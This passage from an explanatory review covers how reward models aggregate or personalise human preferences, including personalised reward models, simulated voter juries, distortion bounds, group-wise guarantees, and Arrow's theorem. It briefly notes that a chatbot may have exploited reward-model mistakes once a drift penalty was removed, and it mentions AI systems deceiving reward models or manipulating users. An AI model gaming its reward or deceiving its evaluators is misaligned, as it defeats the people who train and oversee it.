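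The individual results are also discouraging. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy, 54%, produced the second-best chatbot under both methods. Two others, with accuracies of 66% and 67%, made the chatbot worse on average than it had been before reinforcement learning. The researchers had removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, which may have let the chatbot exploit the reward models' mistakes.

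### New users with little history

P-GenRM, a personalised reward model developed at Alibaba (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), writes out its reasoning. It reads a few of a user's past choices, describes what the user seems to want in the current situation, turns that description into weighted criteria and scores each response against them. It can repeat this several times and average the scores. It can also find users with similar preferences and include scores based on their choices.

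The researchers tested it on filtered versions of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The filters kept comparisons where personal taste seemed likely to matter.

| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | Chatbot Arena (131 users) | PRISM (720 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.1% | 58.3% |
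| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| P-GenRM, one scoring | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 scorings and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

With a single scoring, P-GenRM beat the pooled model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM, while the two older personalised methods did worse than the pooled model. Combining similar users with the person's own choices improved P-GenRM's predictions, but on PRISM, representing a person by similar users alone gave less accurate predictions than the pooled model (last row).

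P-GenRM normally uses three of a user's past choices. In a separate test on Chatbot Arena, versions that used only one or two were 59.8% and 64.6% accurate, below the pooled model's 67.2%, and using a fourth did not improve accuracy. A developer would therefore do better to use the pooled model for new users until they have made about three choices.

Zhang and colleagues also report a different kind of test, in which P-GenRM ranked six language models for users with sparse histories from another dataset. The models answered the users' questions, and three judges, two of them among the six, scored the answers by how well they met the users' requirements. P-GenRM's ranking had an average correlation of 0.638 with the ranking from those scores, against 0.619 for a general-purpose model about 30 times its size. With six models and three topics, that lead is the smallest possible difference on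 this measure. A reward model could also rank the six models correctly on average while misjudging many individual users.

The study breaks accuracy down by type of user, which few others do. The researchers sorted the PRISM data into 50 clusters of 18 to 930 comparisons, based on the preferences that P-GenRM had inferred. When every cluster counted equally, P-GenRM's accuracy was 65.2%, almost the same as its overall 65.3%. The accuracy of a pooled model with 70 billion parameters fell from 63.4% to 60.6%, which suggests that it was less accurate on the small clusters.

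This is good evidence that personalisation can help people with unusual tastes, but the clusters are based on P-GenRM's own descriptions of users. If it describes an unusual person as typical, that person is placed in a large cluster, whose average hides the model's errors on them. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across clusters, though with only 18 comparisons, a cluster's figure could easily be off by 11 points. Measuring accuracy for groups that people define themselves, such as religious minorities, would be a useful check.

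### Should reward models stop aggregating?

A chatbot that can learn what each person wants may not need an aggregate reward. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on pooled preferences optimises for an average user who may not exist. When some people want a formal definition and others want an intuitive analogy, a compromise helps nobody. Personalised answers would serve people with minority tastes better and everyone else as well as before.

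This seems right for the college-application chatbot. It could tell poorer students about the Pell Grant and not mention it to richer ones, so neither group would have to outvote the other. But the chatbot still has to recognise which students are poorer. If it learns from a few choices about tone and length, it may never find out, and a student who has never heard of the grant can't express a preference for hearing about it.

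Gârbacea considers several objections to personalisation, including that personalised systems are hard to hold to account because no two users see the same behaviour, and that a system that knows a user's weaknesses can manipulate that user. Another is that a chatbot that always satisfies people's current preferences may give them less reason to reconsider those preferences. In response, Gârbacea proposes limiting personalisation. Under this proposal, style, tone, length and technical level can vary freely. Answers on value-laden or sensitive topics can vary with safeguards, including the right to inspect, correct and delete what the system has learned. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the treatment of content that harms third parties must be the same for everyone.

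This reduces the number of decisions that need an aggregate, but some still do. People disagree about what counts as harm to others and which topics are too sensitive to personalise, and whoever sets these limits decides for everyone. Gârbacea proposes open deliberation and procedures for contesting the limits, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values.

Some decisions can have only one outcome. A hospital can give a kidney to only one patient, and a council has to set one speed limit for a road. Others can be only partly personalised. A social network could hide an insulting comment from the people it upsets, but those people may also object to others reading it. Even a perfectly personalised chatbot needs a default for a new user it knows nothing about.

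### A jury of reward models

A developer could use personalised reward models to predict how each person would vote on a shared decision. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a system that does this and updates its voters as society changes. The system resembles jury learning, but its simulated jurors rank whole responses, and it recruits new jurors over time.

1. Personalise. The developer learns shared components and personal weights, as in LoRe. Freedman also allows negative weights, so a person can dislike something that others want.
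2. Filter. A language model writes several candidate responses. Each reward model on the jury ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one that users see.
3. Adapt. From time to time, the developer puts a small set of the original questions to new participants, keeps the components fixed and fits only the newcomers' weights. They join the pool of jurors, and the oldest jurors can leave it.

Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The experiment used six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire instead of learned components: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the typical weights for each century by hand. For instance, most of the 16th-century people gave high weights to authority and purity and a negative weight to equality. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic language model, wrote the candidate responses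 and rated how far each one upheld the six concerns.

Each simulated person made 20 comparisons, and the system estimated their weights from those choices. The estimated weights put 86% to 91% of pairs of new responses in the same order as the true weights. This is a good result for 20 choices, but the simulation assumes that six known concerns explain everything a person wants, which may not be true of real people.

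Juries of 30 then voted on whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men. The table gives the most common winner across 200 random juries and how often it won under two voting rules. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-place votes.

| Jury | Instant-runoff voting | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 16th century | No, God put men in charge (100%) | No, God put men in charge (100%) |
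| 20th century | Votes for women who earned them through war work (81%) | Votes for women who earned them through war work (97%) |
| 21st century | Yes, with no conditions (95%) | Yes, with no conditions (55%) |
| Equal numbers from each century | No, God put men in charge (67%) | Votes for women who earned them through war work (66%) |

In the mixed jury, the two rules give different answers on whether women get the vote, even with the same kind of electorate, so better predictions would not settle the question. Across three questions, the most common winner was the same under all four rules Freedman tried for seven of the nine single-century juries, but for only one of the three mixed ones. The choice of rule seems to matter most when jurors disagree, which is also when a developer most needs a jury.

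Another question was whether the state should put people accused of witchcraft on trial and punish them. Under every rule, the 20th-century jury's most common answer was yes, though most people who lived in that century would probably have disagreed. The system had recovered its simulated jurors' values fairly accurately, but those values didn't match real people's well. Freedman acknowledges that the weights don't come from historical data and that the winners in uniform groups largely follow from how the simulation was set up.

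Freedman also proves a limit on how far the jury's values can differ from the population's. The total error is at most the sum of three parts: mistakes in estimating jurors' weights, chance differences between the jurors and the population they came from, and staleness from keeping jurors recruited in earlier rounds. If society's values move by at most δ between rounds and the jury includes the last k rounds, staleness adds at most (k − 1)δ/2, which is 2δ for five rounds. Keeping more rounds reduces the error from chance by making the jury larger, but it also makes the jury more out of date.

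The proof measures everyone's values in terms of the original components. If people start to care about something that those components don't capture, such as the welfare of AI systems in a model trained on 20th-century concerns, new jurors can't express it. The developer would have to learn new components, which is the resource-intensive step the system is meant to avoid.

### Can a predicted vote stand in for a real one?

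The argument for replacing voters with a model is that an election's result depends only on the ballots. If the model predicts every ballot correctly, counting its predictions gives the same result as holding the election, at a tiny fraction of the cost. A few mistakes needn't change the result either, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

The last step fails when the mistakes all affect the same people. Suppose 550 of 1,000 people prefer A and 450 prefer B, and the model is 90% accurate. If it is equally accurate for both sides, it predicts 540 votes for A, and A still wins. But if all 100 mistakes are about members of a religious group who prefer A, it predicts only 450 votes for A, and B wins.

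Freedman's jurors share the same components, so a flaw in one component can push many ballots in the same direction. Freedman suggests that a diverse jury would be harder for an AI system to deceive than a single reward model, but this protection weakens if the jurors share flaws.

Missing data creates another bias. Suppose 80% of people belong to a majority and 20% to a minority, and half of each group has no history. If the model assigns everyone without a history to the majority, it predicts a split of 90 to 10. Its predictions are right for 90% of people but halve the minority's share, which would make it harder for the minority to block a statement under the proportional veto.

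People's views may also change once they think about a question. Habermas Machine participants often changed their opinions after reading and criticising group statements, and a model of their first opinions would have missed these changes. Freedman's recruitment rounds can detect that society has changed since the last round, but not what people would think of a new proposal after hearing the arguments. A model could learn to predict considered opinions only if its developer first collected some.

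Predicting someone's vote, even perfectly, is not the same as getting their consent. A doctor who knows that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because the decision belongs to the patient. Voters have a similar power to decide, since they can abstain, vote against their usual preferences in protest, or refuse to take part because they think the vote is unfair. Letting people see, change or withdraw their predicted ballot would restore some of this power, as long as anyone who withdraws can still vote themselves.

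Accurate predictions also don't settle who should have a vote. A simulated election can include people who couldn't take part in a real one, such as the dead, and a third of the seats in Freedman's mixed jury go to simulated jurors from the 16th century. A developer could just as easily include children, foreigners affected by a decision or people who haven't been born yet. There are serious arguments for counting some of them, but somebody has to choose the electorate before a model can predict its votes. Freedman warns that if developers choose the jury, the questions and the voting rule without public input, a system could look democratic and still be unrepresentative.

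### The cost of asking

Defenders of predicted votes can reply that real consultation has many of the same faults. It reaches only some people, often those with free time and strong opinions, and its organisers still choose the questions and the voting rule. It is also slow. At the Habermas Machine's pace of 15 minutes per question, consulting 1,000 people would take 250 hours of their combined time per question, which is impractical for a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day. For most of the chatbot's decisions, the realistic alternative to a predicted vote is a pooled reward model, which nobody voted on either.

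This is a strong reply. If opinion is evenly divided, a real vote among 100 randomly chosen people will typically miss the true split by about 5 percentage points. Predictions for the whole population that are off by 2 points would be closer than that vote about seven times in ten. But a developer can't know that the predictions are off by only 2 points without asking some of the people whose votes are being predicted.

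Predicted and real votes therefore work better together. A developer could use predicted votes for routine decisions, regularly put a random selection of those decisions to real people, and compare the results for each group. Asking 400 randomly chosen people would usually reveal a 10-point bias in the overall vote, though small groups would need larger samples of their own. When the predicted result is close, or when a wrong decision would seriously harm some people, the developer should hold a real vote and give those people time to discuss the question first.

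## Group welfare: how far an aggregate can miss even when choices are predicted well

Votes, whether real or predicted, don't record how strongly people feel. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility a chatbot can lose as a result. They measure the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained chatbot's average utility. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that people get half the average utility they could have had. A training method's distortion is the highest value of this ratio across all possible populations, given unlimited comparisons.

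They assume that each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose between two responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in utility multiplied by a number b. This number is the same for everyone and sets how reliably choices follow utility. A person who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A 73% of the time if b is 1 and 99.3% if b is 5.

### A population whose choices look like coin flips

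Suppose there are many possible responses and b is 5. A minority of 20% value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. When people compare A with another response, the minority picks A 99.3% of the time and the majority picks it 37.8% of the time, so A gets 50.1% of the votes. Changing the group sizes by about a tenth of a percentage point would make the split exactly even. Comparisons that don't involve A also split evenly, because each person values all the other responses equally.

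A's average utility is 0.2, while every other response's is 0.08. But every pair splits 50–50, so nobody can tell from the vote shares which response is A. A pooled model that predicts 50% for every pair gets every vote share right, and its developer can still only pick a response at random. With many responses, the developer will almost always miss A, and the distortion will be about 2.5.

More annotators would only confirm the 50% more precisely. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

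(b/2) × (e^b + 1) / (e^b − 1)

This is about 1.08 at b = 1 and 2.53 at b = 5. So in the worst case, people lose about 8% of the achievable average utility at b = 1 and 61% at b = 5.

The formula is a ratio of two slopes. When a person barely prefers one response, the chance of choosing it rises at a rate of b/4 per unit of utility, or 1.25 at b = 5. The rise slows as the chance approaches 100%, so the average rate between utility gaps of 0 and 1 is only 0.493. Dividing 1.25 by 0.493 gives 2.53. In the example, the majority's weak preferences count at nearly the higher rate and the minority's strong ones at the lower rate.

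Asking each person the same question many times would reveal how strongly they feel, and even two comparisons per person give some information, because somebody who picks A once is likely to pick it again. But this information helps only if the aggregation rule uses it. Under some rules, a response that loses head to head to every other response gets no more probability than it would from a random choice. Gölz and colleagues show that the same bound applies to all such rules, however many comparisons each person supplies. Most standard voting rules are of this kind, and A narrowly loses every head-to-head contest in a population very like the one above.

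### More consistent choices, less information

The bound gets worse as people choose more consistently. The table shows why by comparing someone with a weak preference (a utility gap of 0.1) to someone with a strong one (a gap of 1).

| b | Weak preference: picks the better response | Strong preference: picks the better response | Ratio of the leads over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 9.3 |
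| 5 | 62.2% | 99.3% | 4.0 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 100% | 1.0 |

The strong preference is ten times the weak one. At b = 1, its lead over an even split is also nearly ten times as large, so vote shares roughly track average utility. At b = 50, the two people's choices are almost indistinguishable. We can infer how strongly people care from their mistakes, because they make more of them when they care less. The bound would be infinite if nobody made mistakes.

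The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't account for the extra comparisons that noisy choices require. A developer needs roughly 1,600 comparisons to distinguish a 52.5% share from an even split, but only about 70 to distinguish a 62.2% share.

Gölz and colleagues suggest a plausible value for b by supposing that people pick the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. That makes b about 4.6 and the bound 2.34, which they call quite reasonable for a worst case. A bound of 2.34 still allows a loss of more than half the achievable utility, though real populations may be far from the worst case.

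The bound relies on b being the same for everyone, since otherwise we couldn't use the consistency of people's choices to compare how much they care. Distortion also depends on what counts as zero utility. In the example, adding 1 to everyone's utility for every response would leave all choices unchanged but reduce the distortion from 2.5 to 1.11. The distortion is therefore meaningful only if zero utility has a definite meaning, such as an answer that is useless to the person.

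### Reward scores or head-to-head contests

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, whereas ordinary reward modelling scores each response individually. The developer then uses these predictions to train the chatbot against other versions of itself. The goal is a chatbot whose answers are preferred, on average, at least half the time over those of any other version. If one response beats every other in pairwise comparisons, the chatbot always gives it. Otherwise, it may choose at random among several.

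Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning never exceeds the bound, which is the best guarantee possible for any method that gets one comparison per person. This holds whichever pairs people compare and however close the chatbot must stay to the original one. Ordinary reward modelling has a weaker guarantee. With no limit on drift from the original chatbot, it picks the Borda winner, and its distortion can reach about b when b is large, roughly twice the bound. Its distortion can't exceed the square of the bound, which is about 6.4 at b = 5.

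A limit on drift can make ordinary reward modelling much worse. Suppose b is 5 and people value three responses as follows:

| Response | Value to 97% of people | Value to 3% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

C nearly always beats A and B, but B wins 3.6% of its contests with C and A wins only 3.2%, because the minority votes for B. If C appears in the comparisons 200 times as often as A or B, the contests with C largely determine the scores, and B scores higher than A. This does harm when the original chatbot almost never produced C, because a limit on drift can then prevent the trained chatbot from switching to C. Left with A and B, it will favour B, and the distortion is about 6.5. Yet people asked to choose between A and B would pick A 71% of the time, and Nash learning would take that preference into account.

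An ordinary held-out test would not reveal the problem. Nearly all test comparisons between different responses would involve C, and the reward model would predict more than 96% of them correctly.

Gölz and colleagues show that in cases like this the distortion can grow exponentially with b. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces that growth to the mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the original chatbot produces. If the compared responses come from the original chatbot and the developer caps extreme scores, the distortion is at most a constant times b, and the optimal bound also grows in proportion to b. The paper describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer who prefers ordinary reward modelling can therefore get much of the protection by asking people to compare the chatbot's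 own answers instead of reusing comparisons of another system's answers.

### A guarantee for every named group

A chatbot can deliver high average utility and still serve some group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group that the developer names in advance. They compare each group's utility with what it would get from the best fixed probability mix of responses for that group. Their chatbot needs each user's group memberships as input, which might come from saved instructions or account settings.

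A developer could run Nash learning separately for each group if no one belonged to more than one. But a young parent who works from home may belong to three, and ten overlapping groups can produce more than 1,000 combinations, most of them with very little data. Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), Brodkey and colleagues' method, instead keeps one mix of responses for each group and combines these mixes.

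1. Blend. When a user arrives, the software takes a weighted average of the mixes for all of the user's groups.
2. Compare. The user chooses between two responses, one drawn from the blend and one drawn at random from the rest.
3. Update. Each of the user's groups shifts its mix towards the winner and away from the loser. A group's mix gains weight in later blends if it did better than the blend, and loses weight if it did worse.
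4. Average. After training, the chatbot serves each user the average of all the blends that the software would have given someone with the same memberships.

With enough comparisons, no fixed mix of responses beats the chatbot on average within any named group. The earlier slope argument then limits every group's distortion to the same bound that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of named groups, but smaller groups require more of it. For equal precision, a group that makes up 1% of users needs ten times as many comparisons in total as a group that makes up 10%.

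The guarantee improves when members of a group want similar things. If they all share a favourite response and the limit on drift allows the chatbot to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. Knowing the groups doesn't improve the worst case if membership is unrelated to preferences.

### Four coffees and six groups

To test GLHF, the researchers used the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees. They treated the ratings from 3,369 respondents as utilities. One of the six overlapping groups included everybody, and the other five were based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

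The researchers simulated one comparison for each person in the training set from that person's ratings. The training methods received the comparisons and group memberships but not the ratings. The researchers then used the ratings of held-out people to calculate how much each group would get from the coffees each method served. They recorded the distortion for the worst-served group in each run and averaged it across runs.

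In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic language model, rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing each of 16 personas.

| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, synthetic ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with named groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everybody in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

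Under Nash learning, the best fixed mix would have given the worst-served group 28% more utility than it got. Under GLHF, the figure was 8%. The second row uses the same algorithm without the groups, so most of the improvement came from treating groups differently.

The last row shows that handing out the four coffees at random served the worst-off group better than either method that learned from the whole population. Both methods raised average utility across everybody, so a developer who checked only the average would have counted them as improvements, but they left several subgroups worse off than random service would have.

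Unlike the accuracy tests in earlier sections, this experiment measures how the aggregate affects each group. The relevant evidence is held-out people's ratings of what they would have been served. The experiment didn't score any method on how well it predicted their choices.

The evidence is still limited. In the main experiment, the simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, except in ties. This makes b infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee there. With b = 4, GLHF still did better than Nash learning, with a worst-group distortion of 1.09 compared with 1.27, and both were far below the bound of 2.07. When choices were much noisier, at b = 1 or below, a version of GLHF that asked about random pairs did slightly worse than serving coffee at random.

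The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, and they describe both studies as exploratory. They deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the average, which is where the method should help most. The experiment also involves a single choice among four fixed options, while a chatbot has to write new answers to new prompts.

GLHF protects only groups that someone has named. For the college-application chatbot, the developer would have to name low-income students as a group and know which students belong to it, and some may not want to disclose their income. The method also works by giving different people different answers, so it can't help with a shared decision such as a speed limit.

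### One answer for everybody

MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), applies the worst-off rule to groups instead of individuals. It fits a separate reward model to each group, then trains a single chatbot that treats all users alike to maximize the lowest group's average reward, minus the usual penalty for drift.

Suppose 80% of people value response A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 20% value B at 1 and A at 0. A chatbot that maximises average utility always gives A, so the average is 0.8 and the minority gets 0. MaxMin-RLHF without the drift penalty gives each response half the time, so both groups get 0.5. GLHF would give each group its favourite, and everybody would get 1.

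Once trained, a MaxMin-RLHF model can be used without knowing who is asking, so the method suits decisions that must be the same for everybody. But it would still split the responses evenly if the minority were 1% of the population, for an average of 0.5 when 0.99 was possible. As in the consensus experiments, scores fitted to comparisons also have no natural zero, so which group counts as worst off can depend on an arbitrary choice of where to set it.

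A developer could instead set a minimum for each group and maximise average utility above it. If the minority in the example must get at least 0.3, the chatbot gives B 30% of the time, and the average is 0.62. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate such compromises when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. The method treats limits on harm to individuals or groups as constraints and includes maximin as a special case. It requires each person's weights to be on a comparable scale, and someone still has to choose the minimum.

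Protecting the group with the worst predictions is a different goal from protecting group welfare. Brodkey and colleagues contrast their method with Group Robust Preference Optimization, which minimises the largest training loss of any group. A group whose members choose inconsistently will have a high loss even if the chatbot serves it well, and a group with a lower loss may still be far from its best possible result.

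### Arrow's theorem and majority cycles

Some limits on aggregation don't come from missing information about intensity. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- it produces a ranking whatever rankings people submit
- it ranks A above B if everybody prefers A to B
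- its ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two
- no single person's preferences always prevail

The theorem assumes that the rule's only input is people's rankings, free of error, so better prediction can't help. Every rule must violate at least one of the conditions. Borda count violates the third, which is why, in an earlier section's example, adding a slightly worse copy of B could reverse the order of A and B. A utilitarian sum avoids the theorem by using the strength of people's preferences, but comparisons reveal that strength only imperfectly. Nash learning produces a mix of responses rather than a ranking, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

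Majority rule can fail the first condition because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever response a chatbot gives, there is another that two thirds of people prefer.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use these vote shares to show that no set of scores can fit a cycle. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-thirds majority requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but score differences around a loop always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. Even with perfect predictions for every pair,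 no response would win a majority against both of the others. Nash learning would give each response a third of the time.

Dong and colleagues also find that a more detailed reward model can make cycles harder to avoid. A model that can't distinguish A from C has to score them equally, so it never learns the cycle. A richer internal representation captures more of people's preferences, but also exposes more cycles that scores can't fit. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, total error was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. That is a reason to choose an intermediate size for predictive fit, but leaving a cycle out of the model doesn't determine which response people should get.

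People can disagree without majority preferences forming a cycle. For example, if people cared only about length, and each preferred answers closer to their own ideal length, at least one answer would never lose a majority vote against another.

### Scoring a response above one that everybody prefers

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward model can violate Arrow's second condition, unanimity, even though it looks like the easiest to meet.

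Such a model scores a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. The proof assumes that each person's preferences also follow a weighted sum of these features, and it covers a broad family of training losses that includes the Bradley-Terry loss. The linear restriction is essential because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, an unrestricted Bradley-Terry model always respects unanimity, since Borda count does.

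Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure using an example with a single annotator, who gives a weight of 0.5 to a response's first feature and 1 to its second. The squares of the model's weights must add up to 1.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Value to the annotator | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
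| B | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The annotator ranks the responses A, B, C. Training puts nearly all the weight on the first feature because that gives A the largest lead over the other two. As a result, the model ranks B below C, with an average loss of 0.45. Weights in the annotator's own proportions would rank all three responses correctly but have a higher loss of 0.56, so a developer who chose between the two models by loss would pick the one with the wrong ranking.

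With several annotators, the failure can occur without an explicit limit on the weights. When annotators disagree about other pairs, a large score gap on those pairs increases the loss whichever option it favors, which limits the weights in much the same way.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible models, where the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and limited weights. They also show that a linear model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two responses in each pair are always equally far apart. These conditions are idealised, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing which pairs people compare.

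Another option is to change the aggregation rule. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that ranks one response above another whenever every annotator does, and that reproduces the majority's ranking whenever a linear model can express it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a practical algorithm that violates these two conditions less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model does, on both synthetic and real preference data.

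These theorems prove that failures can happen, not that they are common in large reward models. Hundreds of annotators also rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when a developer trains on a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, treating each as a voter. Two or three principles will often agree, and a response that is both less helpful and more toxic could then get the higher score. A few reversed pairs would barely change overall accuracy, so a developer should measure accuracy separately on the comparisons where every annotator or principle agrees.
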